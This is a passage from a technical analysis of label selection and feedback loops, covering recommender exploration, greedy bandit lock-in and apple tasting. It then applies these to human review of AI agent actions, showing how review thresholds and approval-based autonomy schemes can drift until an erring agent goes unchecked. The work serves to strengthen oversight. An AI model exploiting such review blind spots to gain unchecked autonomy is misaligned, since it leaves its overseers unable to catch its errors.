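Later findings are less uniform than those of the two models. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining them every month. They started from real records of Amazon purchases and music listening on Last.fm, and varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always.

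On the Amazon data, similarity between users more than doubled under three of the recommenders when users always followed recommendations instead of never following them. On the Last.fm data, where people's histories overlap much less, the largest increase was about 15%, and one recommender made users slightly less alike. Retraining a recommender on its own recommendations therefore does not always make users more alike.

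Each user's own consumption became less diverse over time on both datasets, at every rate of following recommendations, including zero. When simulated users ignored the recommender, they drew 80% of their options from things that were generally popular or that they had consumed before. Some of the narrowing must therefore come from these assumed habits rather than from the feedback loop.

Researchers have studied the problem more thoroughly than they have tested remedies. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tried a remedy over repeated rounds of retraining or on a live platform. They classified ten of the 24 as involving live users. They cite simulations in which a correction worked at first but failed after more rounds, so a remedy that passes a single test on old data may not last. They add that a loop that makes popular items more popular can be beneficial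 if the items are popular because they are good.

### Exploration on live platforms

Exploration means showing some lower-scoring items so that the platform can learn from them. People click less on unfamiliar items, so the drawback is easy to see. The benefit is harder to measure, and an ordinary experiment can miss it completely.

In an ordinary experiment, the platform randomly splits its users into two groups and explores with only one of them. But both groups draw on the same videos, so if the exploring group discovers a good new one, the system soon recommends it to the other group too. Both groups' models also learn from the same pool of clicks. As a result, both groups benefit from the exploration, although only the exploring group experiences the downsides of exploring.

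Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users by splitting the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only one 5% of the videos, while another 5% of users see only a different 5%. One group got the normal system. The other got the same system with some places reserved for new or little-watched videos, which the system chose because they were similar to what the user had watched before.

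Once a video had collected a set number of positive responses, it left the reserved places and had to compete normally. Su and colleagues counted only what happened after that, so the extra exposure could not inflate the result directly. The reserved places turned up future hits that the normal system would have left unseen. With exploration, 119% more videos got over 100 positive responses within a week, and 58% more got over 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the higher marks, from 10,000 responses to 10 million.

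Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger supply of such videos by hiding a random share of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The argument for exploration thus combines two experimental findings, that exploration enlarges the useful catalogue and that shrinking the catalogue leaves fewer users satisfied. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of a larger catalogue may level off.

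A third experiment comes closest to the problem of selected labels. Su and colleagues separated the records of an exploring system from those of a normal system, trained one model on each set, and then ran both models in the same non-exploring system. The model trained on the exploring system's records made less uncertain predictions and satisfied users better, and its lead was still growing after three months. Because both models served users in the same way, the gain came from the difference in their training data.

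In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. They object that splitting the catalogue is expensive and gives users in the experiment a worse service. Instead, they show one group of users only old content. The other group also gets new content, with an equal amount removed at random to keep both catalogues the same size. Better retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploring, and the extra successful visits due to new content grew by 24% in North America between 2024 and 2025. Pinterest also improved its models in that time, and people may like new things for their novelty, so the gains can't all be attributed to exploration.

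### Why boosting failed at Taobao

Results on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao were much less encouraging. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the simple remedy of adding random items from categories that a user had not seen in the past 15 days. Users encountered 0.12% more new categories, and video views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant.

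The two experiments differ in almost every respect that matters.

| | Su and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar items** | New or little-watched videos | Categories new to the user |
| **How the system picked them** | By similarity to the user's history | At random |
| **How they reached the screen** | Reserved places | Competition with all other candidates |
| **What the experiment split** | Users and videos | Users only |
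| **Main outcome** | Videos' later success | Users' immediate behaviour |
| **Duration** | Up to three months | More than a week |

Taobao's test could hardly have detected a benefit from learning, because its groups shared a catalogue and Fan and colleagues measured only what users did during the test. It does show that random unfamiliar items gave users no measurable benefit while it ran.

Poor selection is part of the reason. Taobao's model overestimated clicks by about 15% for items in categories unfamiliar to the user, compared with 4% for other items, and by 24% when the platform boosted the unfamiliar ones. Fan and colleagues explain that when the model has no data on a user's interest in a category, it falls back on the average for people who do engage with that category. Pinterest found the opposite error: its model underestimated new content. Both findings can be right, because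 an item new to the whole platform has no past clicks to support a high score, while an item new only to one user may have performed very well with others.

Choosing carefully who sees each item also reduces the number of showings needed for exploration. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a live test, splitting both users and items, in which choosing the audience more selectively cut exploratory showings by 20% while the pool of items fit to recommend grew by 10%.

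Taobao randomly selected which items were considered for ranking, but its ranking model still determined which of them users saw. The resulting clicks were therefore not a random sample of responses to unfamiliar items. A company's labels would have the same flaw if it drew unchecked messages at random and then used its error model to select which of them a person should read.

Taobao eventually kept a list of items that the model had scored highly in the past 30 days but that had never appeared on the user's screen. Showing these items raised the number of new categories that users encountered by 3.5% and completed views by 2.6%. This method is clearly better than random boosting at pleasing users but much weaker at correcting the model, because it relies on scores that may be wrong. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it "inherits the ranker's blind spots". In agent review, the equivalent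 would be for reviewers to spend spare time on the unchecked actions with the highest estimated error rates. They would catch some errors with little effort, but they would get to a type of action last if the company wrongly considered it the safest.

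## Why a rule that never explores can keep its first mistakes

In machine learning, a rule that always takes the option with the best current estimate is called *greedy*. The review policy in the running example is greedy, and so is a recommender that shows only its highest-scoring videos. When a greedy rule underrates an option, the wrong estimate can persist because the rule no longer collects the data that would correct it, a problem known as lock-in.

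Researchers usually study the problem as a *bandit*, named after slot machines. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and sees the reward from that option, but not the rewards the others would have given.

### One unlucky try

Suppose option A succeeds 70% of the time and option B 50%. A learner that doesn't know these rates tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher success rate so far. There is a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that A fails on its only try while B succeeds. A's recorded rate is then zero. B's rate can fall but never reaches zero, because its first success stays in the record, so the learner never tries A again. Over 10,000 rounds, it gets about 2,000 fewer successes than it would have got from A.

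A milder underestimate would have corrected itself. If A's observed rate were 60% after a few more tries, and B's were 65%, the learner would pick B until B's observed rate fell below 60%, then try A again. An underestimate of A can lock in only if it is lower than B's true rate.

A larger first sample makes this rarer. After 20 tries, the chance that A's recorded rate is below 50% is 1.7%. But no fixed number of tries brings the chance to zero, and in the runs where this happens, the loss grows as long as the rule is in use.

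### Decoys

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when a greedy rule can get stuck. Their learner may start with knowledge that rules out some combinations of success rates for the options. In each round, it finds the remaining combination that best fits the results so far and picks the option that would be best if that combination were true.

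A *decoy* is a wrong combination that the learner's own experience will never contradict. The option that is best under the decoy is not really the best, but its success rate under the decoy is correct. For example, if A actually succeeds 70% of the time and B 50%, then "A 40%, B 50%" is a decoy. If the learner believes this decoy, it will pick B and see B succeed half the time, as expected.

The main theorem applies to any finite list of possible combinations. If the list contains a decoy and the learner starts with one try of each option, there is a positive probability that the learner picks the decoy's best option in every later round, so its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the list contains no decoy, the expected loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever data the learner starts with, so the average loss per round shrinks towards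 zero.

The probability of getting stuck may be tiny, because the theorem guarantees only a minimum that shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows or as the differences between the possible combinations narrow. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge this. Their result shows that lock-in can happen but does not establish how often it does.

Prior knowledge can remove the decoys. Suppose the learner knows that the two success rates add up to 120%, and early results happen to suggest 65% for B and 55% for A. It picks B, and B's observed rate falls towards 50%. Because the total is fixed, each try of B is also evidence about A. The learner's estimate for A rises as its estimate for B falls, and it switches to A once B's estimate drops below 60%. Slivkins and colleagues don't credit the greedy rule for such successes, because they prove that without decoys, any learner will do well if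 it avoids options it has already identified as inferior.

Such helpful knowledge is unusual when all rounds are alike. In several standard families of bandit problems, including those where an option's payoff is a linear function of its features, almost every problem has a decoy.

### When varied cases do the exploring

Greedy rules do better when each round brings a different case and the learner can see how the cases differ. *One-armed bandit process with a covariate* (2013) describes an early model of this kind, which Woodroofe studied in 1979. The learner chooses between an option it already understands and one whose payoff is a visible score *X* minus an unknown constant θ, plus noise.

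Suppose that checking a message with score *X* saves *X* − θ dollars on average and that scores range from 0 to 10. The true θ is 3, but the company believes it is 6, so it checks only messages that score above 6. Those checks save $3 more than expected on average, so the company lowers its estimate of θ and begins to check messages that score between 3 and 6. It learned about the less risky messages from the riskier ones, without exploring on purpose. Woodroofe proved that in his model the greedy rule approaches the best possible performance as future results are given more weight.

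The example would fail if no message scored above 5, because the company would check nothing and go on believing that θ is 6. It would also fail if θ were different for low-scoring messages, because the checks would measure θ only for messages that score above 5.

Later work generalises both conditions. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that with two options and linear payoffs, a greedy rule is optimal in the long run if the cases are varied enough. It also proposes Greedy-First, a rule that starts out greedy and explores deliberately only if a test shows that its choices aren't producing enough information. Slivkins and colleagues find that in linear models even slight variation removes the decoys if it affects every feature of every option. Decoys can return when some feature appears with only one option, and they are the usual case when the model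 assumes only that similar cases have similar payoffs. Variety therefore helps only with a formula that correctly extends results from the cases the rule tries to those it doesn't.

Greedy rules also do well in practice. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, compared methods on a large number of datasets. A method that favours uncertain options did best, but a plain greedy rule came a "surprisingly close second". This is good evidence against assuming that exploration is always worthwhile. However, *RIE-Greedy* (2026) cautions that the existing analyses in favour of greedy rules apply only to linear payoffs, highly varied cases and environments that don't change. The last condition fails for a company that replaces the model behind its agent every few months.

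Some rules that look greedy explore as a side effect. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies learners that are penalized for straying from a random reference policy. A strong penalty keeps their decisions random enough to cover the alternatives, but this exploration fades as the penalty weakens. A review threshold has no such randomness, because it always treats actions with the same estimated error rate the same way.

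None of this helps the company in the running example, because it estimates a separate error rate for each type of action and so learns nothing about messages from reviewing refunds. It could instead fit one formula to all three types, using features such as the customer's language or the amount of money involved. It would then have to assume that the formula holds for messages that nobody has checked.

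### Apple tasting

Review differs from an ordinary bandit in that the company doesn't see the resulting loss when it auto-approves an action. Researchers call this the *apple tasting* problem, after a story by Helmbold and colleagues about a packing plant. A worker judges apples by their appearance and can taste any that look bad. Tasting a good apple wastes it, and skipping a bad one sends it to market. The worker learns nothing about the apples they don't taste.

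In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) point out the same structure in factory inspection and credit card fraud. Their model applies directly to agent review, where tasting is review and skipping is auto-approval.

The decoy theorem does not cover problems where the learner can't observe its own payoff. But Grant and Leslie note that after the losses are rescaled, apple tasting becomes a bandit with two options, one of which is always worth zero. In the running example, that option is auto-approval, and the value of a review is measured relative to it. With reviews at $1 and uncaught errors at $50, a review is worth −$1 if the action was right and +$49 if it was wrong, and the company sees which. If the error rate is *p*, a review is worth 50*p* − 1 dollars on average.

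The true error rate for messages is 3%, so reviewing one is worth 50 cents. If the company believes the rate is 1%, it values a review at −50 cents and prefers auto-approval. Auto-approval is worth $0 at either error rate, so the mistaken 1% belief is a decoy.

File changes, with a true error rate of 1%, have no decoy. The only harmful mistake would be to believe that reviewing them is worth more than $0, but the company would then review them, and every review would be evidence against that belief. This is why the company corrected its mistake about file changes but not the one about messages.

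### Greedy and passive learners

A rule that fits a statistical model instead of separate averages can still keep its first mistakes. In *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) consider a learner that sees labels only for cases it accepts, as a bank sees repayment only on loans it grants. The learner starts with a random sample of labelled cases and refits its model as new labels arrive. A tenth of all cases share a pattern of features that has nothing in common with the rest, and the true value of these cases is slightly above the cutoff for acceptance.

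Suppose the first sample contains 100 of these unusual cases, the labels have a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is 0.1 above the cutoff. In a linear model, the estimate then has a standard error of 0.1, so it has a 16% chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the learner rejects all such cases from then on and never gets another label for them. Labels from the other nine-tenths of cases can't correct the estimate, because the features don't overlap. If the true value is closer to the cutoff, the mistake is more likely, but each wrong decision does less harm.

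A simple alternative is to label every case for a while and then fix the rule permanently. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano call this a passive learner. It avoids the trap if the first sample is large enough for the number of decisions that will follow. In their analysis, the required sample grows as the two-thirds power of the total number of cases, so a million cases require roughly 10,000 labels, ignoring constants. The company that reviewed 200 actions of each type chose that number without considering how many actions would follow, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

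Passive learning is also slow. The passive learner is guaranteed to bring its average loss down to ε after on the order of 1/ε³ cases, compared with about 1/ε² for a method that keeps accepting cases when its estimate is uncertain. Halving the loss therefore takes eight times as many cases with the passive learner and four times as many with the other method. Both figures are upper limits from proofs, so fewer cases may be enough in practice.

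### How many mistakes are unavoidable

The theory of apple tasting is about how many mistakes a learner must make if the cases arrive in the least favourable order. A needless check and a missed error usually count as one mistake each, so the results are in mistakes rather than dollars.

Suppose an agent performs an unlimited variety of actions, and exactly one type is always wrong while every other type is always right. A learner that saw every outcome would make only one mistake, because the first error would reveal the faulty type. Under apple tasting, where the learner sees an outcome only if it checks the action, a learner that approves everything misses every error, and one that checks each new type may never stop making unnecessary checks.

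A sensible compromise for 10,000 actions is to let each type through 100 times and then check it once. If the type is faulty, the learner has missed 100 errors. Every needless check comes after 100 unchecked actions of that type, so there are fewer than 100 needless checks. Missed errors and needless checks therefore total fewer than 200. Checking earlier would add needless checks, and checking later would add missed errors. The best waiting time is about the square root of the number of actions.

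Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, prove that the number of mistakes in this problem must grow with the square root of *T*, the number of cases. They also show that every noise-free problem falls into one of three classes, in which the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, grows as √*T*, or grows in proportion to *T*. The √*T* class does not exist with full feedback, so the missing labels are its only cause.

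The difficulty depends heavily on the direction of the imbalance. If every type but one were faulty, a learner could check everything and make only one mistake. Problems with a finite number of possible rules are also easy in principle. For example, with three types of action and no noise, checking each type once would show which are faulty.

A result by Helmbold and colleagues shows where the extra mistakes come from. Suppose a learner with full feedback makes at most *M*₊ needless checks and misses at most *M*₋ errors. A learner that makes some of its checks at random can then keep its expected number of mistakes under apple tasting to

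*M*₊ + 2√(*T M*₋).

If both limits are 10 and there are 10,000 cases, the total rises from 20 to about 642. The missed errors account for the whole increase, because each needless check produces a label and so still counts only once.

Real verdicts are noisy, because an agent that gets 3% of its messages wrong gets the other 97% right. A learner should therefore be compared with the best fixed rule available to it, which also makes mistakes. Raman and colleagues prove that in every learnable problem, the number of extra mistakes a good learner makes beyond that rule's grows roughly as √*T*, where *T* is the number of cases. This settles a question that Helmbold and colleagues had left open. Ignoring constants, the learner averages one extra mistake per 100 cases after 10,000 cases, and one per 1,000 after a million. A greedy rule that is stuck with a wrong estimate keeps making extra mistakes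 at a constant rate.

These are worst-case results, and greedy rules can do better on ordinary data. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano cite spam-filtering tests in which Sculley found a simple greedy strategy more effective than the randomized method of Helmbold and colleagues.

Exploration can be deterministic, as in the compromise with 100 unchecked actions. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) shows that a deterministic method can learn whatever a randomized one can. It makes only slightly more mistakes when labels are free of noise, but it can make many more when they are noisy. If the best available rule makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, the formulas give about 200 mistakes for a randomized learner and 1,100 for a deterministic one, again ignoring constants. Randomness is therefore most useful when labels are noisy, as they are in agent review.

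So far the cases have arrived in an order the learner can't control. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order, as a company does when deciding which job applicants to interview next. Reviewers with a backlog could do the same. One of their methods keeps a list of the rules that are still plausible and checks the case that the largest share of them would flag. Each needless check then eliminates many rules. In some problems, choosing the order means that mistakes grow at most as the logarithm of *T*, instead of as √*T*.

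In other problems, choosing the order of checks hardly helps, because a clean result for one type of action is almost no evidence about the others. Suppose a backlog contains 100 types of action with 100 actions each, and at most one type is faulty. A reviewer who checks one action of each type can make 100 needless checks, but skipping those checks can leave 100 errors undetected.

### Retraining to the opposite extreme

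In the examples of lock-in so far, the wrong estimate did not change. It can also get worse, as in the lending example by Valdrighi and colleagues, where refitting moved a model to the wrong end of its range.

Each applicant has one feature, *x*, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. All of them would repay. The model has a single adjustable number θ, between 0 and a maximum *B*, and estimates the probability of repayment as

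σ(θ*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)).

The lender accepts an applicant if this estimate is at least 50%, and sees repayment only from those it accepts.

To fit the model, the lender picks the θ with the lowest average penalty, where the penalty is larger the less probable the model considered the actual outcome. Across the whole population, the average penalty is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this curve is σ(θ) − 0.1. When θ is zero or more, σ(θ) is at least 0.5, so the slope is always positive and the penalty is lowest at θ = 0. The model then gives everyone a 50% chance, and the lender accepts everyone.

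Suppose instead that the lender starts with θ slightly above zero, say 0.01. The estimate for the larger group is then just under 50%, so the lender accepts only the smaller group. The average penalty among accepted applicants is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so refitting moves θ to *B*. If *B* is 3, the model gives the smaller group a 95% chance of repaying and the larger group 5%, although everyone in the larger group would have repaid. In the next round, the lender accepts the same people, and refitting leaves θ at *B*.

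After the refit, the average penalty across the whole population rises from about 0.7 to 2.7. Judging by its own records, the lender would think the refit was a great success, because the average penalty among accepted applicants falls from about 0.7 to 0.05.

Selection caused this only because the model uses a single number for both groups, so a higher estimate for one forces a lower estimate for the other. With a separate estimate for each group, refitting would have left the larger group's estimate just under 50%, which is ordinary lock-in. In Woodroofe's model, a shared constant let the checked cases correct the estimate for the rest, but here it makes that estimate much worse. The difference depends on whether the formula is right about the unchecked cases, which can't be determined from the checked ones. Valdrighi and colleagues built the example to show how large the gap can get, so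 it doesn't indicate the typical size.

They also ran a more realistic lending simulation, with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each and credit scores that respond to the lender's decisions. One method, which reused data from earlier rounds, performed almost the same as refitting on the latest accepted applicants alone. This makes sense if the earlier models had rejected much the same people.

A method designed for the worst case among rejected applicants came much closer to the result with full data. However, it requires an estimate of how much repayment rates can differ between similar applicants, which the lender can't get from accepted applicants alone. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this from data, they used a small set of applicants accepted at random.

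## How a review threshold drifts toward auto-approval

The company in the running example never had a good estimate of the error rate for messages. Its estimate for refunds started out better. Reviewers found 10 errors in the first 200 refunds, and the company rightly kept checking them. But a type of action that starts under review may not stay under review. Even if the company keeps its threshold at 2%, its estimate for refunds can fall below it while the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

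Suppose the true error rate for refunds is 4%. Each review costs $1 and would prevent an average loss of $2 if the reviewer caught every error, so the company should review every refund. Bad luck, careless counting or inattentive reviewers can still lead the company to stop reviewing them. The numbers below are illustrative, except for the detection rate, which comes from an experiment that did not involve refunds.

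### Unlucky windows

A company has good reasons not to keep old verdicts forever. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that a track record describes the model, prompts and surrounding software that produced it, so it may no longer apply once any of these changes. Old data also makes improvement harder to see. If an agent's error rate fell from 5% to 1% after 1,000 reviews, the average over all reviews would take another 3,000 reviews to fall to 2%.

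So suppose the company estimates the error rate for refunds afresh from each window of 50 reviews, and stops reviewing them if the estimate is below 2%. One error in 50 is exactly 2%, so refunds leave review only after a window with no errors at all. Each refund has a 96% chance of being right, and the chance of 50 right ones in a row is

0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 13%.

The chance of at least one clean window in ten is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. The first clean window ends the reviews, so the company stops collecting labels. This happens even though the reviewers caught every error, the company counted correctly, and the agent is no more reliable than before.

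Bad luck does much less harm when it keeps unnecessary review in place. File changes have a true error rate of 1%, so they don't need review, but about 40% of windows will contain at least one error, which keeps file changes under review. The company then does 50 more reviews and gets another chance to stop. On average, file changes leave review after fewer than two windows.

The same calculation for other error rates shows how little the rule discriminates over time.

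| True error rate | Is review worth its cost? | Chance of leaving review in one window | Chance within ten windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | Yes | 22% | 91% |
| 4% | Yes | 13% | 75% |
| 6% | Yes | 4.5% | 37% |
| 10% | Yes | 0.5% | 5% |

Every type eventually leaves review, because no type is certain to produce an error in every window and none returns once it has left. Even a type with a 10% error rate will more likely than not have left after about 134 windows. If the company also stopped reviewing at exactly 2%, a type could leave with one error in a window, and the chance of refunds leaving in any given window would rise from 13% to 40%.

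Keeping all past data helps a great deal, because a chance run of few errors then has to bring down the error rate of the whole record. Refunds stay under review as long as their recorded error rate is at least 2%, or one error per 50 reviews, and at a true rate of 4% they average two. The first 200 reviews found 10 errors, when 4 were enough to keep reviewing. Refunds would drop out only if later reviews found seven fewer errors than the one per 50 required.

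Let *q* be the chance that the lead ever shrinks by one. A window with *j* errors changes the lead by *j* − 1, so the lead must afterwards shrink by *j* more, which has probability *qʲ*. Averaging over the possible values of *j* gives

*q* = (0.96 + 0.04*q*)⁵⁰,

and the solution below 1 is about 0.19. The chance that the lead ever shrinks by seven is *q*⁷, or about one in 100,000. Refunds are therefore safe from this kind of accident if the company keeps its old data.

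Most of the remaining risk comes from the first decision, before the company has built up any lead. A type of action with a 4% error rate has a 4% chance of producing three errors or fewer in its first 200 reviews, which would end its reviews. Later decisions add about 1.5 percentage points in total, however long the company continues. With 100 such types, the company would wrongly stop reviewing five or six, compared with nearly all of them under fresh windows. It could not tell from its records which five or six they were.

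### Counting unchecked actions as clean

A database that marks every action as "no error" unless a reviewer objects makes the error rate look too low. If the company also uses that rate to decide how much to review, it will review less, record fewer errors, and underestimate the rate even more.

Let *r* be the share of refunds that reviewers check and *p* the true error rate. Reviewers who catch every error find errors in a share *rp* of all refunds, and this becomes the company's estimate. Suppose the company then reviews in proportion to the estimate, so that next month's share is *k* times as large. The new share is *krp*, which is the old one multiplied by *kp*. After *n* rounds, the share is

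*rₙ* = (*kp*)ⁿ *r*₀.

If *k* is 20, the company reviews every refund when its estimate is 5% and half of them when its estimate is 2.5%. With *p* at 4%, the factor *kp* is 0.8, so the company cuts its reviews by a fifth every month. The averages below assume 1,000 refunds a month.

| Month | Refunds reviewed | Errors found | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 32 | 3.2% |
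| 3 | 640 | 26 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 410 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 11 | 107 | 4 | 0.4% |

After ten rounds, the company reviews only about 11% as many refunds as it did at the start. In month 11, the agent gets about 36 of the 893 unchecked refunds wrong, which costs nearly $1,800, while reviewing all 893 would have cost $893. A manager looking at this table would still see an agent improving steadily and a review budget shrinking to match. If the company had divided the errors by the number of reviews instead, its estimate would have stayed at 4%, and it would have kept reviewing 80% of refunds every month.

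The direction of the drift depends on whether *kp* is below or above 1, so the tipping point is an error rate of 1/*k*, or 5% in this example. At an error rate of 6%, the factor is 1.2, and a company that began by reviewing half of the actions would soon review them all. The tipping point does not depend on the break-even rate of 2%, so types with error rates between 2% and 5% lose their reviews even though the reviews are worth paying for. This fault is easy to overlook because the worst types of action stay under review, as they should.

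With an all-or-nothing threshold, the change is sudden. The estimate for refunds falls below 2% as soon as reviewers check fewer than half of them, because half of 4% is 2%. A holiday backlog could cause this in one month. The company would then stop reviewing refunds, count all of them as clean, and get an estimate of zero from then on.

Valdrighi and colleagues developed a method for handling missing labels in lending that starts from a range instead. With no other information, the chance that an unlabelled case is positive could be anywhere from 0 to 1. In month 11, therefore, between 4 and 897 of the 1,000 refunds could have been wrong. That range is too wide to be useful for setting a threshold, but it shows that the database default treats the most favourable value in the range as a measurement.

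### Reviewers who miss errors

A company that keeps all its data, counts correctly and reviews every refund can still greatly underestimate the error rate, because reviewers record only the errors they notice. If the true error rate is *p* and reviewers notice a share *d* of the errors, the recorded rate tends towards *dp*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Refund reviewers might do better or worse, but if they caught errors at that rate, a true error rate of 4% would produce a recorded rate of 0.04 × 0.136, or 0.54%. More data would make the company more confident in this figure without correcting it. The first 200 reviews would have about a 98% chance of producing fewer than four recorded errors, so refunds would almost certainly leave review at the first decision.

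Stopping these reviews may be the right decision, because each one costs $1 and prevents an average loss of 27 cents (0.54% of $50). The company gets this decision right even though it never corrects for missed errors, because comparing the recorded rate *dp* with the break-even rate *c*/*L* is the same as comparing the true rate *p* with the adjusted break-even rate *c*/(*dL*). With reviewers this inattentive, the adjusted break-even rate is 14.7%, and the true error rate among refunds is well below that.

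The company's mistake is to conclude that refunds are safe. It expects to lose 27 cents on each unchecked refund, or $270 a month on 1,000 refunds, but will lose $2 on each, or $2,000 a month. Continuing the same reviews would cost even more, $2.73 per refund including the review itself. Both losses are large enough that the company should consider other options. It could lower the maximum refund the agent may issue, stop the agent from issuing refunds if automating them saves less than $2 each, or improve the reviews. At a 4% error rate, a $1 review pays for itself if the reviewer catches more than half of the errors.

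A change of reviewers can look like a change in the agent. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three AI personas playing different kinds of reviewer labelled the same 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The cautious persona considered 45 of the actions safe, and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. AI personas only stand in for people, and the actions were not a sample of ordinary work. Still, a company that replaced a cautious reviewer with a pragmatic one could see its recorded error rate suddenly halve.

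The three faults also speed each other up. A window of 50 refunds has a 13% chance of producing no recorded errors if reviewers notice every error, and a 76% chance if they notice only 13.6% of them.

### Autonomy earned from approval records

Several recent proposals would let an agent earn autonomy through its record under review, which is a sensible alternative to trusting it from the start or never trusting it. The safety of these proposals depends on what goes into the record, and most of them include a warning about this.

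In the simplest version, the system copies the user's habits. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes three tiers of action. The agent carries out low-risk actions without asking, notifies the user about medium-risk ones and allows perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, and waits for approval before high-risk ones. The system could learn the boundaries between tiers, so that it stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. Roitman also warns that users who get too many requests start approving them without reading. A user who has stopped reading also approves everything, so the system could learn to stop asking that user too. This is harmless for web searches, but the learning rule would treat payments the same way unless somebody excluded them.

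Other proposals set a numerical cutoff. Jarmak cites a practitioner's suggestion that an agent should gain autonomy for a type of action once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes, and notes that no measurement supports the number. In the running example, this cutoff would be too lenient even with perfect reviewers. They would approve 96% of refunds, so the agent would gain autonomy over refunds even though its 4% error rate is twice the break-even rate. A cutoff of 98% would match the break-even rate. With reviewers who notice 13.6% of errors, an agent could get more than a third of its actions wrong and still reach 95% approval.

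Jarmak would rather have each team work out its own standard, separately for each type of action. Hundreds of successful service restarts, she argues, reveal nothing about whether an agent can safely replace a set of passwords. Most of her warnings concern ways in which an approval rate can mislead:

- Nine approvals out of ten and ninety out of a hundred are both 90%, but the first is much weaker evidence. A 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to nearly 100% in the first case and from 82% to 95% in the second.
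- A reviewer may approve every database query, but only after correcting which customer's data it touches. The approval rate is then 100%, and the agent would repeat the error every time if left alone.
- Leaving out proposals that reviewers rejected or never answered makes the agent look better than it is.
- Reviewers under pressure may wave familiar actions through. If unmodified approvals and reversals of completed actions are both rising, the agent should not get more autonomy.

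She adds that some failures are so rare and so serious that an agent could never complete enough reviewed actions to show that it avoids them, so a clean record is no reason to stop reviewing actions that could cause them. She acknowledges that her evidence for the whole procedure is thin, consisting of one practitioner's article and one controlled study of how well people understand what an agent does.

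*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most explicit promotion rule. The rule divides an agent's outputs for each skill into windows and calculates the share in each window that a person had to correct. For the agent to move up a level, this share must be at or below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the company has an automatic quality scorer, enough outputs must pass that too, and a person has to authorize the promotion.

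Comparing a window with an earlier one provides little protection against luck. Suppose each window has 50 refunds, the error limit is 2%, reviewers catch every error, and the agent's error rate stays at 4%. The agent will still meet the limit, with no more than one error, in 40% of windows. In 28% of windows, it will meet the limit and also make fewer errors than it did three windows earlier, because a lucky window is usually compared with a less lucky one. The quality scorer might still block the promotion. The person who authorizes it would be less of a safeguard if their only evidence were the same lucky window.

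Weber and Taneja also acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking, so they would monitor reviewers' attention and periodically plant errors to test it. They would also have the system automatically demote an agent when its correction rate gets too high. But at the top level, people step in only in exceptional cases, so they make few corrections. If the system counts every uncorrected output as good, the correction rate will stay low whatever the agent does. Automatic quality scores and a check for unfamiliar inputs continue, but neither will necessarily detect an agent that gets 4% of ordinary refunds wrong. The small pilot tested how the quality scores responded to changes, but did not test whether the promotion rule picks the right skills.

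Some frameworks use incident records to help decide how much autonomy an agent gets. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* outlines one with four levels, from "Intern" to "Principal". An agent must pass five gates to move up, one of which is its incident record, and any significant incident automatically demotes it. In a worked example from *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a team lets an agent update software dependencies on its own, relying on automated tests and a vulnerability scanner. The team treats a quarter without incidents as a reason to revise the autonomy given to such updates.

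A quarter without incidents is stronger evidence of a low error rate when a larger share of errors cause incidents. Suppose the agent makes 100 updates in the quarter and gets 4% of them wrong. If every error caused an incident, the chance of a quarter without any would be 2%, so having none would be strong evidence that the agent's error rate is below 4%. If only one error in 20 caused an incident, the chance would be 82%, and having none would be very weak evidence. The tests and the scanner check every update, so this record is better evidence than a lack of incidents alone, but only for the faults they can detect.

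*Soei* (2026) proposes a method that relies less on reviewers' habits. It grants a coding agent autonomy for a type of task when the agent meets set standards on a fixed set of test cases, and withdraws it if results from repeated tests or real use get worse, for example after a change of model. The tests produce labels whether or not anyone reviews the agent's live work, so a drop in reviewing cannot cut them off, but the tests are useful only to the extent that they resemble that work. The World Economic Forum also wants organisations to have agreed examples of good results before they expand an agent's authority, and its *AI Agents in Action* (2026) advises starting with work in which mistakes are minor and reversible.

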